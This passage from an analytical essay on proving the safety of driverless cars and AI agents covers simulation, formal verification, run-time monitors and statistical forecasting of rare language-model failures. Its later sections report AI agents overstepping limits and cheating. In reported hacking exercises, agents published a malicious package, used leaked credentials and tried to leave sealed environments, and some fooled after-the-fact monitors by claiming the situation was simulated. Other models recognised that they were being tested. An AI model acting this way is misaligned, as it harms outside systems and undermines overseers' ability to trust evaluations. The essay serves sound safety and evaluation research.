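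Nobody outside Waymo knows whether it had simulated that case. The flood in its announcement was in a suburban cul-de-sac, and the failure happened on a road with a 40 mph limit. Finding the failure in simulation evidently required more than the ability to simulate floods. Testers also had to try a flood on a fast road and not count slowing down as a pass.

A world model is also a learned system with no theory behind it, so it must itself be validated. Engineers can compare components of a conventional simulator, such as its sensor models, with physics or recorded data, and then approve the simulator for a stated use. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that this procedure doesn't work for world models, because they generate futures for which no recording exists. A world model also learns mostly from ordinary human driving, so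 it is least reliable after the car does something unusual, which is often what testers most want to examine.

They propose five levels of evidence. At the first, the model only has to produce coherent video. At the second, it must also respond to what the car does. At the third, its developers must state under what conditions and for how long its responses hold. The fourth requires a way to tell the simulator's errors from the car's. A pass in the simulator counts as evidence of safety only at the fifth level, where developers have shown by measurement that good results in simulation predict good results in reality.

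Oefinger and colleagues tested two openly available driving models, Vista and Epona, against the lower levels. Vista produced the more realistic video by the standard measure, but it carried out a commanded manoeuvre in only 33 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for Epona and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The simulated car stayed within half a lane of its commanded path for an average of 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. Neither is long enough to replay the Tempe crash, in which 5.6 seconds passed between detection and impact. Both models are older than Waymo's and may be considerably worse, but the result is a good reason not to judge a simulator by how realistic its video looks.

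A newer paper, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), reports closer agreement. It tested a driving program on real camera images and on its own simulator's versions of them. The program made the same choice to go or stop for 99.0 per cent of the images, and its planned positions four seconds ahead typically differed by only 15 centimetres. But the program makes a new plan about every half second, so if the disagreements about going or stopping were spread evenly, there would be about one a minute.

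That check covers the images but not the behaviour of other road users, who repeated their recorded movements. A recorded driver will not brake if the simulated car does something new, so the traffic seems more aggressive than it was. Other simulators learn to make drivers react, but *Beyond Simulation* (2025) finds that existing ones are biased towards scenes in which the model controls every vehicle, whereas in a test outside software controls at least one.

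*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, provides the most direct comparison with real driving. It tests six versions of a driving program in a learned simulator and on real roads or tracks, and the two rankings agree. The correlations have absolute values of 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for braking too late. With only six versions, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98. A developer can reasonably use such a simulator to choose between versions. But correlation does not establish a failure rate, because a simulator that showed exactly half of every version's failures would still correlate perfectly with real driving.

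Driving programs can also overfit to a simulator, learning features of its usual test scenarios instead of how to drive. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent programs in CARLA, a widely used simulator, on new kinds of scenario with unfamiliar objects, and found that many had overfitted. The paper argues that success in CARLA is necessary for success in the real world, though not sufficient. It may not be necessary either, since a program could fail in CARLA because the simulator's graphics are unrealistic and still recognise the same objects on a real street.

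### The effect on the five premises

Simulation mainly weakens premise 5, that sampling cannot establish very low failure rates before release. For situations that a simulator represents well, importance sampling can reduce the number of runs a thousandfold or more, and a developer can complete them all before the public encounters the car. Simulation also weakens premise 4 somewhat, because a search can find dangerous combinations of known factors without trying all the others.

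Simulation helps much less with situations that nobody has modelled. Suppose a simulator correctly shows that a car's death rate in the situations it covers is a tenth of the human rate. If situations missing from the simulator add deaths at half the human rate, the car's true rate is 60 per cent of the human one. Simulating another billion miles would make the estimate for the covered situations more precise, but would not measure the deaths from the missing ones.

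Developers can estimate the size of that gap only from real driving. For example, after each new incident on the road, they can check whether the previous day's version of their simulator could have produced it.

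## Proof and run-time safety limits

A simulated run or a mile on the road covers one case, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Formal verification is therefore the most direct challenge to premise 3, that the evidence for an autonomous system must come from tests.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Suppose a driverless shuttle bus must never move with its door open. Its software tracks whether the bus is moving and whether the door is open, so there are four possible states. It starts the bus only if the door is closed, and opens the door only if the bus has stopped. It may stop the bus or close the door at any time.

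A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. For example, suppose a bus begins stopped with its door closed. The software can then start the bus or open the door, and from either of those states it can only return to the first state. The checker finds only these three states, so the bus never reaches the fourth, in which it moves with the door open, however long the journey and whatever the order of events. If a designer adds an emergency handle that opens the door at any time, the checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the bus starts and then someone pulls the handle.

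If the software tracks the exact speed, it has infinitely many states, so the checker cannot list them all. Theorem proving can establish a claim about every reachable state without listing them. Here the claim is that the speed is zero whenever the door is open. This is true at the start. The software speeds up only when the door is closed and opens the door only at zero speed, so if the claim is true before a step, it is still true afterward. The claim therefore holds after any number of steps.

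But the software gets the speed from a sensor. If the sensor sticks at zero, the door may open when the true speed is 15 m/s, and both proofs will still be correct.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, an unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and took up less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

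Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that an aircraft collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Earlier testing on 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a bad answer in an encounter that had not been simulated.

Each network has 300 hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which case applies to each unit, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can settle questions about it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues' program splits a unit into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. For one of the "directly ahead" properties, it made about 52,000 splits across 42 networks and took just under eight hours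 in total.

The program failed entirely on one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried, and it failed on four networks for another. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

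Newer tools calculate bounds on what each layer can output. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes their sum and their difference, then adds the two results. The answer is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only the range of each intermediate result bounds both the sum and the difference between −2 and 2, and therefore bounds the total between −4 and 4. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses this example to show how loose bounds arise. Such bounds are never wrong, but in a deep network they can become too wide to prove anything. Better tools track how the results depend on the inputs, and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are still too wide.

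These methods have improved greatly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled every ACAS Xu question within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The table gives the best tool's results on three sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
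|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Road-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to what the tools can prove about it. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The road-sign networks are much smaller than VGG-16, but no tool proved any of the claims about them, mostly because the claims were false.

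Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network larger than VGG-16, with about 1.07 billion weights in a single hidden layer architecture, but they did so to measure how much memory the calculation takes, not to prove anything useful. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method relies on a safety factor that removed the errors found in 450 sample checks, so it still depends partly on testing.

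The tools also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What the proofs are about

The VGG-16 proofs establish much less about the network than the ACAS Xu proofs do. Each shows that, for one photograph, the network's label stays the same when some or all of the pixels change slightly. Another set of questions in the competition uses pictures made of 3,072 numbers, each of which may stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale of 256. These changes produce up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. All of them would look the same to a person, so a proof that covers every one still covers only one situation.

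Researchers settle for this because they don't know how to formally specify what they want to prove. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead" can be defined as a range of numbers. A camera's inputs are pixels, and "there is a pedestrian" has no agreed formal definition in terms of pixels. Labeling a million photographs would give a million examples but no rule for classifying the next one. If researchers used a second neural network to identify the images that contain pedestrians, the proof would establish only that the two networks' outputs match.

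A rule such as "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves perception, decision and action. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers describe these in quite different terms. Engineers may be able to verify each part separately and still struggle to combine the results into a claim about the whole car.

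One way around this is to prove the weaker claim that the decision-making program never chooses an action that is dangerous according to the information it has. This is often feasible because such programs work with a limited number of facts instead of raw images. Such a proof would not have helped in Tempe. Uber's software never predicted that the woman would cross, so a planner proven never to drive into a predicted path could still have hit her.

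Even with well-defined inputs, engineers can write the wrong specification. Katz and colleagues tested a property stating that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The property did not hold for 35 networks. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. If the specification had been too weak instead of too strong, the proof would have succeeded and nobody would have had a reason to re-examine it.

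### Rice's theorem

People sometimes argue that proof is hopeless because Rice's theorem (1953) showed that program behaviour is undecidable. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "accelerate". Suppose one could. Given any program P that never outputs the word itself, we could add an instruction to output "accelerate" once P has finished. The algorithm would then determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

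So no checker can return a correct answer for every program. But engineers don't need one, because they can still prove that a particular program is safe, as with the shuttle's door, and reject any design they fail to prove safe. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". For some restricted kinds of program, a checker can always return a correct answer. This is true of Katz and colleagues' problem, because a fixed ReLU network has only finitely many combinations of cases. The obstacle there is computing time, since trying them all could take longer than the age of the universe.

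Verification can become undecidable again when a system runs in a loop for an unlimited time with unlimited memory or exact numbers. Even then, undecidability has no bearing on the two main obstacles for cars, which are defining safe driving and describing the road.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can avoid proving much about a complex program by limiting what it can do. In a design called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple monitor checks its state. If the machine gets close to a state from which it could no longer reach safety, the monitor hands over to a simple backup controller. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between the two controllers. The complex controller can therefore be an unverified neural network, since the monitor will block its dangerous commands.

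The monitor must act early enough for the backup to stop the car safely. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 50 metres from an obstacle and the backup needs 45 metres to stop it, a monitor that checks every half second is too slow, because the car covers 10 metres between checks and has only 5 metres to spare.

Verifying a run-time monitor is probably the most practical use of proof for learned systems, and Zhao and colleagues hoped to get much of their prior confidence from it. Its main weakness is that the monitor needs sensors too. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, even a verified monitor will apply its rule to that wrong distance. Engineers can give the monitor a simpler sensor, such as radar, but simple sensors produce false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for every false alarm is also dangerous. Uber built its one-second delay into the Tempe car for this reason.

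Monitors also need a safe state to put the system into when they detect a problem. A reactor can shut down, but a car that stops may be standing on a railway crossing or on a person's foot. Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid some roads or stop altogether. Somebody has to specify and verify that choice.

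*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that grasps debris in space. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for the arm. In experiments, run-time monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced deliberately. The experiments also showed that some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

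### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The most influential attempt to define safe driving mathematically comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driverless-car technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to guarantee that a driverless car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop them from hitting it.

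"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" begins by arguing against proving safety by mileage. It puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumes society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving at 30 mph, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

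Their figure is too low for what they want to show. It allows for one expected fatal accident, but 95 per cent confidence requires three, which would take about 90 billion miles. The rate they assume for human drivers is also about three times the one Kalra and Paddock used. These two factors of three explain why they give only 30 million miles for matching human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Correcting for both strengthens the case against relying on test mileage, though they chose the target of a thousandfold improvement themselves.

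In place of mileage, they propose rules that a car can follow at every moment. The simplest is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. The front car suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The safe distance is

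d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car covers before stopping, and the last gives the front car's.

With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds of driving.

Whenever the gap shrinks to d, the rear car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof has the same form as the one for the shuttle's door. The car starts in a safe situation, and a collision can happen only after the gap has shrunk to d. The required response then prevents a collision, by the definition of d, and leaves the car either stopped or at a safe distance. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks to d again. The proof doesn't depend on how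 the driving software works, so developers can use the rule to limit what a neural network can make the car do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and areas hidden from view. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that they wrote the rules as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection by using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rules do not collide. The proof covers only motion along the lane.

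A more serious problem is that the guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to about 45 metres. A rear car that kept only 40 metres could hit it at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h, without breaking any rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. Raising B makes this less likely but lengthens every gap. If B is infinite, the car must treat all traffic ahead as stationary, and in this example it needs 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers, which is sensible, but regulators would then be choosing how much risk to accept.

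The proof also assumes that the car detects the vehicle in front, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on data to support this assumption. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough if at least two independent sensing systems can detect every object. If each system failed in one hour in 32,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But testing cannot establish that kind of independence, as Butler and Finelli found for separately written programs, and heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner together. RSS therefore replaces the mileage argument for planning, but much of that argument still applies to perception.

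### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the cost of expert labour limited formal proof to small and critical programs, but that is changing fast. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read all 17 million lines or trust the AI, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

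The same approach should make a car's conventional software, including its monitors and backup controllers, much easier to verify. AI can also help build verification tools. The runner-up in the 2026 verification competition was Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote the code from their instructions. It gave no wrong answers. AI may also find short proofs about large networks that existing methods miss, although NP-completeness gives reason to doubt that a short proof always exists.

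The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal target because mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what it states. People still disagree about what to prove about a driverless car. For example, it is easy to prove that a car never hits anyone if it never moves, but that car is useless. An AI that writes both a program and its proof could satisfy a careless specification in a similarly useless way, or in a way that is more dangerous and harder to notice.

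*Spec2Weights* (2026) describes small networks that are written by language models and certified against a specification. It warns that a network based on an outdated tax schedule is certified as readily as one based on a current schedule. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for reasoning about neural networks in Lean, addresses the related risk that the certified network differs slightly from the one that runs. Lean can help with that mismatch because both networks are mathematical objects, but it cannot check assumptions about the physical world, such as whether drivers ever brake at 10 m/s².

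Somebody has to measure how often the assumption fails. If it may fail only once in a billion hours, the measurement takes as many hours as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' mileage test, but the data are much easier to collect. Developers can gather them before putting any driverless car on the road, from ordinary cars with human drivers, who cover about 3 trillion miles a year in the United States alone. Unlike test miles, which a software update may invalidate, these data remain valid unless the new software changes how other people drive around the car. Proof can therefore turn a question about the car into easier questions about traffic, but only for the assumptions that somebody has thought to write down.

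## AI agents that have no fixed operating conditions

Engineers can list assumptions about braking and lane changes because they know a car will drive on roads. The makers of an AI agent know much less about where people will use it. Such an agent is a program that uses a general-purpose language model to carry out tasks by itself, with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. One user may ask it to cancel a subscription and the next to repair a company's database, each in their own words and with their own files. Its makers can prohibit some uses, but this does not define an operational design domain, because every other use is still allowed.

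This makes premise 4 ("too many situations") harder to escape than it is for cars. Testers usually respond by sorting situations into classes, but language models can treat two requests differently even when any person would put them in the same class. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimate that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but about once in five when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs most potently, the worst of that request's rewordings.

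### What 10,000 clean runs show

Suppose testers run an agent 10,000 times on independent tasks drawn from real use, and it never does anything harmful. By the same formula as for cars, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of harmful acts is

1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3 in 10,000.

If people use the agent ten million times a day, that bound allows anywhere from zero to 3,000 harmful acts a day. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point, that "zero is not a rate", about models that typically show no failure in 2,000 runs.

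To bring the bound down to one harmful act a day, testers need 30 million runs without a harmful act. That many tests would be impractical for a car, but an AI agent can be copied, and its failures hurt nobody inside a properly sealed computer. If each run takes a minute, 10,000 copies working in parallel can finish all 30 million in 50 hours, whereas Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of cars would need 12.5 years to reach its easiest target.

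The advantage shrinks for long tasks. Some agents now work for 20 hours on one assignment, and at that length the same 10,000 copies would need almost seven years.

Testers can also stop an agent halfway through a task, change one thing in front of it and run the rest a hundred times, which crash investigators cannot do with a driver. Repetition matters because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When they let it choose at random and made each request 10,000 times, it answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once.

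### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a pass. Measuring the probability of a harmful answer shows how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test.

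They begin by measuring, for each test query, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000), but the developer wants to know Q(100,000) or more. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the score −ln(−ln p) follows the shape called Gumbel. The score of the worst query in n then rises in a straight line with ln n, which is the same as

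−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. For the worst query in 10,000 it falls to 2.67, which means the query fails about once in 460 tries. For the worst in 100,000 it falls to 1.78, or about one failure in 60 tries. The developer can therefore expect a query that fails quite often, although no query in the test failed more than once in 10,000 tries.

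Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 per cent and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 on average. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but I would not want a regulator to use them to set a limit.

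A second experiment tested something closer to an agent. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those that set a model up as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking or similar action in multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points in the cases where no test instruction had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an error of 18 points.

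The method relies on an assumption about the shape of a curve instead of a theory of how the model makes decisions. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, though people who want to misuse a model will change their queries until one works. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but the increase from 1,000 test queries to ten million uses a day is four.

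### Successors in 2026

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because estimating the probability of a harmful answer of any kind took too many samples. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling, which testers of driverless cars use to simulate rare crashes. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and give each answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful answer.

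The method needs access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. It also shares the main weakness of importance sampling, which is that it will usually miss any kind of failure that the alteration does not make more common. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Over an agent's run of thousands of steps, the importance weights would probably become very uneven, as they do in long simulated drives.

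Outside testers rarely have access to a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The method raises a threshold in stages. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, four such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. But they generated the prompts with a mathematical recipe, and the estimates vary substantially with the recipe. They say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

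OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test based on real use. The company takes recent conversations with an old model, deletes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, then compared them with what happened. The median error across these and retrospective predictions for earlier releases was a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

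This method is the best answer so far to the objection that nobody knows an agent's operational profile, because a company with millions of users already has a sample of that profile in its records. The sample will be out of date if people give a more capable model different work, and the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate would still occur about 50 times a day in a service that handles ten million messages daily.

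Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools can change the systems they act on. OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. Another program, which had to tell the simulated sessions from real ones, initially classified the simulated ones as real 11.6 per cent of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original files and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

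### Models that recognise a test

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a language model can often tell a test from real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this by showing them 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

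Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 10,000 clean runs, only the 1,000 it failed to recognise are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, so the upper bound on its rate of harmful acts rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 harmful acts a day. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs of these tests can establish a bound.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, which does not establish that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when researchers strengthened or weakened models' recognition of tests, behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Other researchers added or deleted written remarks about being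 tested and found at most small effects. Deleting a remark may leave the recognition intact, because a model's internal activity can indicate a test even when its output does not mention one.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

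More realistic tests are an obvious way to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI's replayed conversations seem to work well. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and nearly 100 per cent of traditional evaluations.

### When the test was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercise connected to the internet.

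The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the Python software people install. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a credential leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real.

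Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic then reran the transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

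Testers used reruns with another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to find out which factor drove its decision. In its reasoning, the model identified its target as a real company.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company's web address was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
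| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This model's behavior changed greatly in response to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the situation was real. A tester who had varied only how realistic the exercise looked would have learned almost nothing about how to stop it.

A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, abandoned its attack once it worked out that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off only about one time in 18, so the original transcript alone would have been falsely reassuring.

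Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation, others suggested reality, and the task had no permitted solution. Neither condition is unusual on its own, and as in the Tempe crash, testers could have covered the combination with little effort if someone had listed it.

After the incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents occurred across seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. But when the company recreated the circumstances in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but most of the gap is presumably because the circumstances arose so rarely. An agent that faces those circumstances every day could therefore cause severe harm far more often than the overall rate.

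Anthropic's three recreated scenarios also rank the models differently.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave its sealed environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The last scenario imitates an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Someone who had run only that scenario would have passed all four models. The newer two look better in the other scenarios, but whenever they did serious harm in the hacking exercise, they described the situation in their reasoning as fake, which it was. The simulation therefore cannot show what they would do on the real internet. The percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because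 an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Monitoring an agent while it works does not require anyone to predict the situation, and Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block attempts to leave a sealed environment, reliably catch these behaviours. A different monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it also treated the written claim that everything was simulated as true. When the reasoning was removed from the transcripts, it flagged about half.

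### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results for many companies' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

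Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, and a company choosing an agent for similar work has good reason to prefer the first model.

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure cheating and did not draw them at random from what people ask agents to do, so it would be a mistake to multiply 0.8 per cent by ten million daily uses and predict 80,000 cases of cheating a day. The average also does not show how the cheating was spread across scenarios. It would be 0.8 per cent if agents cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and in none of the other 24, or if they cheated occasionally in many scenarios. In the first case, most users would never see cheating and a few would see it often.

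More runs of the same 25 scenarios would not show how the model behaves in a new one, because the sample size for that question is the number of scenarios. If the 25 were a random sample of all tasks and the model cheated in only one, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of all tasks that would lead it to cheat at least as readily as that one did would still be about 18 per cent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version of the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated hacking exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this version carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour between versions, or the low cheating rate may not extend to hacking. The two sets of results don't show which explanation is right. Measured rates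 can also be too low because some cheating goes unnoticed. AISI treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about bigger ones. Anthropic has some evidence for this from a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the production models ever did. The absence of bad behaviour is a much less reliable sign that a model is safe. Mythos 5 also made no attacks in that scenario.

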